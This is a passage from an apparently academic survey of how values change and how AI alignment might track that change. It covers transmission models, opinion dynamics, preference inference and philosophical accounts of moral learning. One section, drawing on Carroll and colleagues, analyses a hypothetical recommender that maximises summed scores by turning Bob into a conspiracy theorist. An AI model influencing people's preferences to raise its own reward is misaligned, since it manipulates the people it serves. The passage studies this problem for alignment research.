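Replacement changes a society's values only if the newcomers' values differ from those of the people they replace. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models how children come to share or reject their parents' values. Suppose a fraction q of adults accept a norm and the rest reject it, and each adult has one child. Parents who accept the norm pass on their view directly with probability τ₁, and parents who reject it do so with probability τ₂. A child whose parent fails to pass on their view copies an adult picked at random.

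The supporters lose a child when a supporting parent fails and the child then copies an opponent, which happens at the rate q(1 − τ₁)(1 − q). They gain one at the rate (1 − q)(1 − τ₂)q. Subtracting the losses from the gains leaves the model's basic equation:

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(τ₁ − τ₂)

If the probabilities are fixed, the side that is better at passing on its view eventually takes over completely. Bisin and Verdier wanted to explain why minorities so often survive, so they made the probabilities depend on how hard parents try. In their model, parents care about their children but judge the children's future choices by their own preferences, an assumption they call *imperfect empathy*. Parents therefore want their children to share their values, and they spend time and money on this, for instance by choosing a neighbourhood or a school.

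Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ stand for how much worse parents on each side would find it if their child took the other view. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, give the solution for the case in which the cost of effort rises with its square:

τ₁ = (1 − q)Δ₁ and τ₂ = qΔ₂

Parents in a large majority make little effort, because a child who copies a stranger will probably pick up the majority view anyway. Parents in a small minority try hard. This keeps both views alive, and the population settles at

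q* = Δ₁ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂)

Suppose 40 percent accept the norm, Δ₁ is 0.6 and Δ₂ is 0.4. Supporters succeed directly with probability 0.36 and opponents with probability 0.16. After one generation, support is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.448, or 44.8 percent. Although no adult changes their mind, support keeps rising until it reaches 60 percent, where the two probabilities are equal.

Swapping the two Δs would make support settle at 40 percent instead. In this model, the long-run share depends only on how much each side minds having children who disagree, so a view can spread because its holders are less tolerant. Bisin and Verdier also show that parents overall put too much effort into passing on their views, since much of that effort cancels out.

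Later versions allow more than two views. The 2023 review describes one in which people belong to the left, the right or the centre. If people at each extreme object to the opposite extreme at least twice as strongly as they object to the centre, they work so much harder than moderates to pass on their views that the moderates eventually disappear. Society polarises, again without any adult becoming more extreme.

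### Arguments that more people accept

Parental effort does not easily explain why American opinion moved so fast on gay rights and barely at all on abortion. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the difference lies in the kinds of argument available to each side. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, set out the model's four assumptions:

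1. People regularly hear arguments about moral issues.
2. Liberals and conservatives both accept arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, while arguments about purity, loyalty or authority carry weight mainly with conservatives.
3. People on both sides agree about which kinds of argument support which position.
4. An argument is more likely to change someone's opinion if it is of a kind they consider relevant.

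Suppose fairness supports one position and respect for authority supports its opposite. Liberals who hear both arguments will tend to move towards the first position. Conservatives may move either way, so their conversations with each other produce no overall trend. But they sometimes talk to liberals, who increasingly argue for the first position, so conservatives drift towards it too, lagging behind the liberals.

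To test this, the researchers measured each position's advantage by asking people to tick the kinds of argument that could justify each side of an issue. The score is the fraction of the four widely accepted kinds that someone ticks for "yes", minus the fraction they tick for "no". If someone ticks fairness and harm for "yes" and liberty for "no", the score is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. Liberals' and conservatives' scores correlated at 0.92 across 27 issues, which is good evidence for the third assumption.

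The model predicts that the position with the advantage will be more popular among liberals than conservatives, will gain support in both groups, and will gain it faster the larger its advantage. Eriksson and colleagues report that studies of American and British surveys support the predictions about trends. The advantage also helped forecast changes in opinion by a poll's next wave, several years later, which is a harder test than fitting past data.

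Eriksson and colleagues also predicted that, if discussion drives the change, liberals who often discuss politics should be more likely to hold the advantaged positions than liberals who rarely do. They found this pattern in two American surveys, of 4,395 and 17,653 people, and found little association among conservatives. The surveys can't rule out that holding these positions makes liberals keener to talk. Experiments provide more direct evidence. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues to test whether the kinds of argument that persuade liberals and conservatives differ in the way the model assumes. Eriksson and colleagues cite experimental work by the same pair in support of the fourth assumption.

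The model describes people changing their minds in conversation, but panel studies rarely find adults doing so. Gay rights fits both the model and the panel data. On issues where opinion moves more slowly, arguments may mostly affect people young enough to be forming their opinions, and polls would then shift as these people replace older generations. Repeated polls of different people would look much the same whether opinion shifted this way or through adults changing their minds.

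A trend of this kind involves reasons, unlike one that comes from parental effort alone. But the score is based on the kinds of argument people recognise, so it measures how widely a type of argument appeals, and a bad argument about harm counts as much as a good one.

### When group decisions change the group

A society's decisions also change its values. Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, added this feedback to voting theory. Their main example is MoveOn, an American advocacy group with millions of members and a handful of staff. When the group campaigns for a cause, its members' preferences among causes usually shift, which should affect what it campaigns for next.

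Their model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices with uncertain consequences. The state is the full list of members' rankings, and the action is the cause the group picks. Each member has a transition rule, Pᵢ(new ranking | old ranking, chosen cause), which gives the probability of each new ranking. This is the transition rule T from the individual models, with the group's decision as an input. A policy assigns a choice to every state, so it amounts to a voting rule. The number of states grows very fast with the number of members. Three causes can be ranked in six ways, so a group of ten has 6¹⁰ possible states, or about 60 million. Parkes and Procaccia keep the calculation manageable by grouping members whose preferences change in the same way.

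The model also needs a reward, which the system's designer chooses. The policy maximises this reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The staff might reward only their favourite cause, or consensus, giving a point whenever the group picks a cause that a majority prefers to every alternative.

Even the second goal can produce odd results. Suppose two of four members rank cause A first, the other two rank C first, and all four prefer A to B. No cause has a majority over every other, so no choice earns a point today. If campaigning for B would lead everyone to rank C first, while campaigning for A or C would leave them divided, the best policy is to pick B, even though everyone prefers A. Parkes and Procaccia therefore look for the best policy that also obeys fair voting rules, such as never choosing an option when everyone prefers the same alternative.

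That rule would exclude B, but the staff could still choose among the remaining causes according to how each would change the members. Voting rules of this kind assess each decision against people's preferences at the time, so they do not directly limit deliberate efforts to change those preferences for later votes.

### Giving AI systems a record of changing values

An AI system trained on the values of one period may keep applying them after people's values have changed, and if enough people rely on it, it could slow further change. *ProgressGym* (2024) was an early attempt to address this problem. It provides nine centuries of historical text, 18 language models representing past periods, and three kinds of test for algorithms: following values as they change, predicting how they will change next, and managing the feedback that arises when people and AI systems influence each other's values.

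*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) addresses the easier task of updating a system after values have changed. The method first learns a small set of dimensions along which people's preferences differ, so that a few weights can describe each person. A "jury" of these personal models then ranks several answers an AI system might give, and a voting rule picks the winner. Over time, new participants answer a short set of questions, and the method estimates their weights and adds their models to the pool of jurors without repeating the demanding first step.

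Since nobody has data on future values, Freedman tested the method on simulated people from three centuries. Their weights cover six moral concerns, and Freedman chose the typical weights for each century by hand. Each century has two camps, such as a traditionalist majority and a reformist minority in the sixteenth. Averaging over the camps gives these weights for three of the concerns:

| Century | Equality | Authority | Purity |
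|---|---|---|---|
| 16th | −0.83 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| 20th | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 21st | 0.84 | −0.07 | −0.21 |

The method recovered each person's weights from simulated choices well enough to put 86 to 91 percent of pairs of answers in the right order. Juries from different centuries usually chose different answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When a jury had members from all three centuries, the outcome could depend on the voting rule. On gender equality, the sixteenth-century jury's favourite answer won most often under two of the four rules, and the twentieth-century jury's favourite won most often under the other two.

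These results show that the procedure can work when the basic dimensions are right. They are not evidence about what people in the sixteenth century valued, because Freedman assumed the differences between the centuries. The method also uses a weight vector with a fixed list of concerns, so it cannot represent a new one.

Freedman also worked out how far a jury can lag behind the population. The distance between two distributions is the average amount that people's values would have to move to turn one into the other. If the population moves at most δ between rounds and the jury includes people from the last ω rounds, the lag from including jurors from earlier rounds is at most (ω − 1)δ/2. With five rounds and a δ of 0.1, that is 0.2. Using fewer rounds reduces this lag but leaves fewer jurors, who may represent the population less well. The calculation is the same whether people changed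 their minds or others replaced them, so the method would treat the two towns at the start of this section alike.

A system that follows a trend accurately has a correct record of what people value now, and one that predicts it well has found some regularity in how values change. Neither result shows that the change is an improvement. *ProgressGym* describes its aim as learning how moral progress works, but to learn that from history, one must first judge which changes were progress. Freedman's method involves no such judgment and, as Freedman points out, does not depend on the direction of time. Given the three simulated centuries in reverse order, it could follow them from the twenty-first back to the sixteenth.

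## Why the same shift can have several causes

A method like Freedman's records what people value but not how they came to value it. Knowing a person's values isn't enough to explain why they changed, because people can come to hold the same values in different ways. We also can't tell what a person values from their choices alone, because the same choices fit many combinations of values and errors of reasoning.

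### From choices to values

To infer that Ben prefers the gated town because he now lives there, we have to assume that he chose well by his own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked out what an observer can infer without that assumption.

They describe a person with three objects. A *reward function*, R, scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. A *policy*, π, lists what the person does in every situation. A *planner*, p, turns the reward function into the policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of the person's good reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees the policy at best, and has to work out both the planner and the reward function from it. With the scores from the running example, all of these pairs put Ben in the town:

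| What Ben wants | How he chooses | City against town |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom 0.3, safety 0.7 | Takes the higher score | 5.6 to 6.4 |
| Freedom 0.7, safety 0.3 | Takes the higher score, but fear adds a point to any place with a wall | 6.4 to 6.6 |
| Freedom −0.3, safety −0.7 | Takes the lower score | −5.6 to −6.4 |
| Nothing at all | Always picks the town | 0 to 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. Their proof uses a planner that returns π whatever R is. Such a planner can pair Ben's behaviour with any values, so his behaviour alone rules none of them out. Watching him for longer would not help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what he would do in every situation. The result also weakens the earlier proposal to ask Ben where he would live if he knew the city was calm, because his answer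 separates changed beliefs from changed weights only if he reasons sensibly.

A scientist would probably dismiss the last two rows of the table as absurd and look for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and found that it does not help:

1. Any pair that reproduces Ben's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct that behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself.
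2. A pair with no wants and a fixed routine, as in the last row, needs hardly anything beyond the behaviour. It is therefore among the simplest pairs.
3. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner takes only a few extra symbols and leaves the behaviour unchanged. The third row, where Ben hates safety and reliably picks what he hates, is therefore about as simple as the first.

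They also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than these odd ones, because it has to describe each human bias in detail. It would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture could be wrong, since the shortest description of people's behaviour may include what they want and how they reason. In that case the sensible account would be among the simplest too, but it would still have almost no advantage over its mirror image.

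*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that builds on the paper, points out that when two theories in physics make identical predictions, a physicist can use either one equally well. Someone who wants to help Ben is in a harder position, because the first and third rows predict the same behaviour but call for opposite kinds of help. Whatever a helper does, some reward function consistent with all of Ben's behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the largest loss possible.

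People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that nobody can know what anyone wants. But behaviour alone can't support these judgments. People must also share what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as reasoning well. For example, assuming that nobody reliably picks what they hate rules out the third row. Choosing between the first two rows requires a more debatable assumption about when fear is a mistake and when it is part of what a person cares about. People's assumptions also differ. The paper cites one study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles.

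Data on how a person decides, as well as what they decide, can also narrow the possible explanations. In the paper's example, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker, but her opponent has been playing with great confidence. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money, and call because her cards make her likely to win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and call because his confidence suggests that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, yet both fit her decision. An observer who could follow her reasoning would know which goal she had by seeing whether she estimated her chances from her cards or from his behaviour.

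The observer would still have to know which parts of Alice's thinking represent the cards and which represent the opponent. Steven Byrnes raised this problem in an online exchange with Armstrong, saying that even a perfect model of the brain might not help without a rule for identifying beliefs, preferences and biases in it.

The same ambiguity affects manipulation. Suppose an advertisement changes what a person buys. They may still be choosing well but want something new, or the advertisement may have made them choose against what they still want. Both accounts predict the same purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an agent *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves that function badly. Ben's move is a loss by his old weights, so it may count as overriding, but it is not a loss by his new ones. The definition is therefore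 useful only once someone has decided which weights are really Ben's.

### From values to their history

Suppose better data and shared assumptions have settled that question, and everyone accepts the weights in the original table. The four value shifts are identical, so any rule that uses only the weights must classify them all the same way.

A fuller model might do better if it also covered how the influence works and how the person judges it at each stage. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of this kind, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process* or DR-MDP. It extends the type of model that Parkes and Procaccia used for group decisions, and has five parts:

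M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. Each cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, so it is broader than a value state.
- A is the set of actions open to another agent, which in their examples is an AI system.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the transition function. It gives the probability of each new combination of world state and cognitive state, given the current combination and the agent's action.
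- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to an action and its result. There is one such function for every θ.

The agent's action is an input to the transition function, so the agent can change the standard by which the person judges it. The separate reward functions also cover hypothetical cases, such as how a person would score an action taken at a time when they would think differently.

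For any given θ, the agent's optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total score under R_θ. Carroll and colleagues call a model *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every θ that the person could reach.

In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts in his natural state. Showing him the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores each step as follows:

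| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the content, even when he would be a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob always wants to see it, even when he would have stopped being one. Over three steps, natural Bob gives a total of 30 to a system that does nothing and −300 to one that always shows the content, while influenced Bob gives them −300 and 300 respectively. No policy is best for both, so the model is normatively ambiguous.

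Adding up Bob's scores as he gives them does not produce a neutral verdict. Natural Bob gives the first showing −100, and influenced Bob gives the next two 100 each. The total over three steps is 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing. Over two steps, the total is 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. A system that maximises this total will leave Bob alone if it plans two steps ahead, and turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans three or more. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores should count, and find faults in all of them.

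### One model, two stories

Most people would probably side with natural Bob and distrust the scores he gives after the system has changed him. Carroll and colleagues show that this reaction depends on the story by telling a different story with the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Energised Diana gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, and she wants to be nudged even when she is later tired and doesn't welcome it.

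Bob's and Diana's models have the same states, actions, transitions and scores under different names. Yet many people would say that energised Diana is the better judge and that the trainer should nudge her. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging her might be paternalistic, but their argument holds as long as the right answer could differ between the two stories. They imagine a system that starts at random in one story or the other. A general rule based only on the mathematics will treat Bob and Diana alike, so if they should be treated differently, the rule is wrong about at least one of them.

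Comparing a system's effects with a baseline can detect influence but doesn't show whether that influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's cognitive states would likely change under the system's policy with how they would likely change if the system always did nothing. By this definition, the system that shows Bob conspiracy theories influences him in the same way that the trainer that nudges Diana influences her.

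A critic could object that the two models match only because they leave out relevant facts. If the conspiracy theories deceive Bob while the trainer is honest with Diana, adding a variable for deception would make the models differ. Carroll and colleagues reply that, in practice, it would be very hard to include everything relevant and get people to express it in their scores. They also prove that a modeller can store the whole history of an interaction in the state and then turn any rule for judging histories into an ordinary reward function. However, the modeller has to choose the rule first, and the proof doesn't show how to choose it.

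The scores also depend on how values are inferred from choices. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer about their current evaluations. Such techniques can treat a person's mistakes as preferences, for instance by inferring that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose. Influenced Bob's score of 100 might similarly reflect a false belief about the world rather than a change in what he fundamentally cares about.

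If the right answers for Bob and Diana differ, then states, transition probabilities and scores cannot determine whether an influence is acceptable, however precisely someone measures them. But a record of what the content claimed, who selected it and whether Bob had a chance to check it might well distinguish his case from Diana's, and standards that judge a change by its history depend on such records. There may also be a plain fact about whether Ana learned something and whether anyone manipulated Ben, but examining their weights won't settle it.

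### Repeated choices from real people

Researchers who study changes in values often have only a series of choices to examine. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, for example, the 404 participants sometimes changed their answers to repeated cases. The researchers used two measures to find out whether the participants were also changing how they decided.

*Response stability* is the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that match their more common answer. Each repeated case appeared twice per session, so someone who completed five sessions saw it ten times. If they chose patient A eight times, their response stability for that case was 0.8. The lowest possible value is 0.5.

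*Model stability* compares the ways of deciding that a person's answers suggest. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They then gave the models from two sessions the same 10,000 random pairs of patients and checked how often the predictions agreed:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85 percent of pairs and would agree on 50 percent by chance, model stability is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7.

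A person can score high on one measure and low on the other. Someone might go back and forth on a hard case, for example, while deciding in much the same way overall. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Responses | Models | People | Pattern over the sessions | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features over time | Fatigue, or preferences becoming settled |
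| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also relied on fewer features over time, but started with more | Fatigue, or preferences becoming settled |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change | Unformed preferences, or careful weighing of each case |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their importance | Unformed preferences, careful weighing, or inattention |

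Some of the evidence points to more than random error. People were less consistent on cases where their other choices suggested only a slight preference. Agreement between models trained on the same person's different sessions also fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. In the last group, a model trained on one session generally became less accurate the further ahead it predicted, with a clear trend in three of four tests. Purely random error would not grow over time like this.

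Other findings are harder to interpret. The researchers' running total of changes in someone's weights can only rise, even if the weights vary at random. Each model is also based on only 60 choices, so erratic answers tend to produce erratic models. The two kinds of stability were in fact closely related, with a correlation of 0.65.

The choices could not show which changes were legitimate, because each pattern in the table has at least two explanations, and these call for different responses from an AI system that learns from the choices. For example, if people in the third group have not yet formed their preferences, the system should wait and ask them more questions, but if they are weighing each case carefully, it could use the preferences they already have and point out inconsistencies to them. The 132 people who completed all five sessions also described their strategies and ranked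 the features, but only at the end, so the researchers had no earlier account for comparison. The study lasted only days and asked laypeople about hypothetical patients, so slower changes in more deeply held values may look quite different.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

Four kinds of evidence could supplement choices and weights:

- Histories would show what Ana and Ben read, who selected it and why, and whether they had a chance to check it. A record made at the time is safer than a later recollection, since Ben may now remember his old neighbourhood through his new fears.
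- Controlled interventions change one suspected cause and hold the others fixed. Researchers could give some city residents the stories that Ben read and others a representative sample of local news, then compare how their weights change. This would measure the effect of the selection, though not whether the selection was wrong. Interventions can also reveal goals. If Alice sees her opponent's cards, learns that she will win and still calls, she probably wants the money. Nobody could ethically assign people to an assault or a repressive government, so for Dev and Carla researchers would have to rely on other evidence.
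- Stated reasons, collected before and after a change, would show whether a person can connect the new weights to something they learned. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting data on people's reasoning for this purpose. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values vary with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and a good manipulator will supply reasons too.
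- Behaviour after the influence stops would show whether the change needs continued support. If Ben's old weights return after six months without crime stories, the stories were probably sustaining the new ones. If Carla wants to travel as soon as the law allows it, she may never have stopped wanting to. A return to old values is not proof of manipulation, however, since Bob and Diana both go back to their starting states as soon as the system does nothing. Nor does a lasting change show that someone learned something. Dev's new weights could last for decades after an assault that took a few minutes.

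## Moral learning in one person

### What counts as learning

Moral learning has to come from good reasons, evidence or experience, so if a fever made someone kinder, that would not be moral learning. Someone who sincerely follows a bad argument to worse values has not learned anything either, although it may feel like learning to them.

Ana's year could have gone differently in ways that look like moral learning but are not. If she had only found out that the city was dangerous, she would have learned a fact, and her weights would have stayed the same. If she had always given safety a weight of 0.7 while telling everyone that she lived for freedom, she might have gained self-knowledge without any change in her values. If she had woken up one morning caring less about freedom, though nothing she had seen, heard or thought gave her a reason to, she would merely have changed her mind.

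Real cases mix these kinds of learning. Suppose Ana visits a neighbour who has not gone out after dark for years. She learns a fact about the neighbour, but she may also learn what it is like to live with fear, which she had never considered when deciding how much safety matters.

### What there is to learn

Philosophers disagree about what makes one set of values better than another, so they mean different things when they say that Ana learned.

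A *realist* thinks that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes or wants. For a realist, Ana learned if the weights she now gives freedom and safety are closer to what they deserve, and if she changed them in response to whatever makes those weights correct. She could be wrong even if everyone agreed with her. Realists have difficulty explaining how people detect such truths.

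A *constructivist* thinks moral truths are the results of reasoning well from some starting point, such as a person's own deepest commitments or the principles that people could justify to one another. On this view, Ana learned if she moved towards the weights that such reasoning supports. If the starting point is personal, someone with different commitments could learn the opposite lesson from the same conversations.

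An *expressivist* thinks that moral claims mainly express attitudes. On this view, someone who says that Ana learned is partly expressing approval of how her values changed, for example because she took other people's fear into account. An expressivist can still say that Ana used to be mistaken, and would have been mistaken even if she had never noticed. But that judgment also expresses an attitude, and nobody can check it without relying on some attitude.

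The three can agree about many cases. For instance, each can accept that a person who notices and removes a contradiction in their values has usually improved those values.

### Taylor's transition argument

Many people assume that reason can settle a moral disagreement only if there are considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to decide the matter. Deep disagreements rarely offer any. The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, argues that we can sometimes do without them by judging the move from one view to the other. His argument has four steps:

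1. A person held view X and now holds view Y.
2. We can explain the move from X to Y as a correction, because it removed an error or made sense of something that X could not explain.
3. We cannot give an equally plausible explanation of a move from Y to X as a correction.
4. The move from X to Y was therefore a gain.

Taylor adapts the idea from Alasdair MacIntyre's work on the history of science. Aristotelian physicists thought that nothing moves without a mover, and searched in vain for whatever pushes a cannonball once it has left the cannon. Theories of inertia solved the problem by holding that continued motion needs no mover. They also explained why the search had failed, while Aristotelian physics could offer no similar explanation of its rival.

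A new view can also succeed at something that holders of the old view considered unimportant. Premodern scientists aimed to understand humanity's place in a meaningful cosmos, so they had no reason to judge their theories by the machines they produced. But those theories implied that practical tinkering would never get very far, and they could not explain why modern science gave people so much control over nature.

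Taylor thinks that in everyday life, the most common way to argue for a change of view is to point to an error that the change corrects. In one of his examples, Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne because he also resents her, and he assumes that nobody can do both. His doubt goes away when he sees that the two feelings are compatible. In another, Pete, an eldest child, screams at his parents and feels cheated. He has been assuming, without ever putting it into words, that the eldest deserves more, and he rejects this assumption once he recognises it. We trust Joe's and Pete's new views because of how they reached them. Joe mostly gains self-knowledge, since he loved Anne all along. Pete changes his view of what family members owe each other, so his case is a better candidate for moral learning.

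Ana's change could fit the argument too. Suppose she used to see a curfew as a serious loss of freedom but wasn't troubled by neighbours who stayed in every night out of fear. Her conversations made her notice the inconsistency, and she came to care more about safety. To go back, she would have to forget the neighbours or find a difference between the curfew and the fear that justified treating them so differently. If she found one, going back would also be a correction, and step 3 would fail.

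The conclusion is only that people who hold X would do better to hold Y, and some third view may be better still. In Ana's case, the argument might show that weights of 0.3 and 0.7 are better than 0.7 and 0.3, but not that they are better than 0.5 and 0.5. Taylor also accepts that such arguments may not settle some disagreements, especially between very different cultures.

### A convert with a flattering story

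Imagine a woman who joins a sect that teaches that doubt is an illness. According to the sect, she used to be sceptical because she was ill, and restless because part of her wanted a cure. The sect also says that her old friends object because they are ill too, and that members who leave have relapsed. She can now describe joining as a correction and leaving as a loss, so she seems to satisfy steps 2 and 3.

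The sect would tell her story about anybody who joined, whatever they had believed before. Since the sect would tell it whether or not she had made an error, the story is no evidence that she made one. Joe's explanation, by contrast, could have been false, because he might never have assumed that love and resentment were incompatible. It also matters whether the convert's doubts troubled her before she met the sect. The Aristotelians knew that they had a problem with cannonballs, but the sect may have taught her to see her doubts as a problem.

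Step 3 also requires hearing the other side fairly. A former member might say that leaving corrected a mistake, because months of little sleep and no outside company had made the teaching seem obvious, and it stopped seeming obvious after a few weeks at home.

The argument can therefore survive the convert's case, but only if we ask what really happened to her as well as whether she can tell a good story. What really happened can be hard to find out. Taylor imagines a parent or social worker offering Pete a correct interpretation of his feelings, which will change him if he accepts it. But a family that really did treat its eldest child unfairly could offer the same interpretation, and an unhappy boy might accept it and later describe his moral growth in the same words as Pete.

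A relativist could object that when people cannot imagine a good reason to go back, this may only show how thoroughly their new view has shaped them. Taylor can reply that a contradiction is a fault by the standards of the old view too. That reply works when the old view contained a contradiction, but Ana's original weights were consistent. If she was wrong, the error must lie in what led her to those weights, such as her neglect of the neighbours. If she had considered everything relevant and still preferred freedom, the argument would give her no reason to change.

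### Aspiration

People also try to acquire values they barely have yet. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who set out to appreciate classical music before they can fully see what is good about it. In her later book *Aspiration*, she uses that word for the rational process of working to care about something new.

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, gives the names Brad and Jane to the two students in Callard's main example. Both take a music class and want good grades. Brad would be happy to get his without coming to understand the value of music. Jane would not, because she wants to value music for its own sake. But she doesn't yet value it that way. She can't say, to her own satisfaction, what she hopes to get from the class, and she promises herself chocolate to get through a symphony.

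Callard asks what Jane's reason for listening is. If it were the grade, Jane would be no different from Brad, and if it were the value of music, she would be claiming a love of music that she does not yet have. Callard answers that Jane has a *proleptic reason*, a single reason with two sides. One side appeals to the person Jane is now, who likes chocolate and good grades, and the other reflects the person she is trying to become. Callard argues that this reason cannot be reduced to Jane's existing desires, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has.

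Aspiration differs from self-manipulation, even though Jane is deliberately changing her own desires and bribing herself to do it. She uses chocolate to keep herself in her seat so that she can hear what is in the music, and she would refuse a bribe that did not help her appreciate it. By contrast, a woman who wants to please her husband by moving to the gated town might read nothing but crime stories until she wants to live there. She chooses the stories because they frighten her, and would choose them even if she knew they were unrepresentative. Her method would work whether or not safety deserves more weight, while Jane's is supposed to work only if she finds something in music to appreciate. If Jane instead ate chocolate during every symphony until the sound alone gave her pleasure, she would be conditioning herself, and the same method would work with the noise of a drill.

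A serious objection to Callard's account is that the aspirant's real reason is available only afterwards. Jane will know why music is worth the effort once she loves it, but she has to make the effort now. If the later Jane's approval were enough to justify the project, the sect could justify itself in the same way, since its members also come to see the point once they have joined. Callard replies that a person can act rationally on an idea of the good that they know is not quite right, an argument Thomason discusses in a review of *Aspiration*. Jane already has some grasp of the value of music and knows that it is defective, which gives her a reason to improve it before she can say exactly what she will find.

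Katsafanas doubts that this requires a new kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge, so he ran for those reasons. As running became easier, he noticed new things to enjoy, and eventually he loved running itself. At each stage he had ordinary reasons to continue. Jane also has ordinary reasons, since music seems valuable to her and people she respects love it. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, similarly argues that if Jane partly grasps the value of music, that can already motivate her.

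If Katsafanas and Wolfson are right, the objection is much weaker, because the aspirant has reasons from the beginning. But those reasons can mislead. Katsafanas points out that Callard's aspirants all have role models, and so does a new member of a sect. Wolfson notes, and Callard accepts, that an aspirant may discover at the end that there was nothing there to value. Aspiration therefore explains how people can rationally take part in changing their own values, but it counts as moral learning only if what they come to value is worth valuing. Some choices, such as having a child, may change a person in ways they cannot imagine beforehand, which raises the separate problem of whether the earlier or the later self should judge the choice.

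### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to record moral learning as data. They wanted AI systems to follow something better than the average of people's current values, because averaging would discard what some people had learned.

A *values card* describes one value by listing what a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice. It leaves out anything that is only a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second would go on the card.

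Each card is a point in a *moral graph*, and the links between cards record judgments about which value is wiser. Value A is wiser than value B in a context if a person who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there, perhaps because A clarifies what was really important about B or balances it with something else that matters. Klingefjord and colleagues took the idea partly from Taylor. They distinguish this gain in wisdom from a "shift in focus", in which a person simply decides that something else is important.

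They tested the method on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. A Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and a third person asks what weapons the rioters of January 6th used. The study then had two main stages:

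1. A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the answer should take into account. If the participant began with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. It then drafted a card for the participant to correct. In all, 97 percent of participants ended up with a card.
2. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser, with the options yes, no and not sure. If a majority agreed that the person had, the graph gained a link.

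In one story, a person who has relied on discipline feels exhausted and uninspired. After chatting with a friend about astronomy, the person happily reads for hours and concludes that curiosity is a better way to achieve things. Participants agreed that this change was wiser where motivation was the problem. They did not rank curiosity above or below a healthy family environment.

The final graph had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small loop, where following the links to wiser values leads back to the start. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 89.1 percent felt that the process represented them well. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 percent agreed that their value was in a fair position. In an appendix, they treat this figure as the share of people who endorsed the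 wiser value over their own, but a person can accept a ranking as fair without agreeing with it.

### Whether agreement shows that a change is wiser

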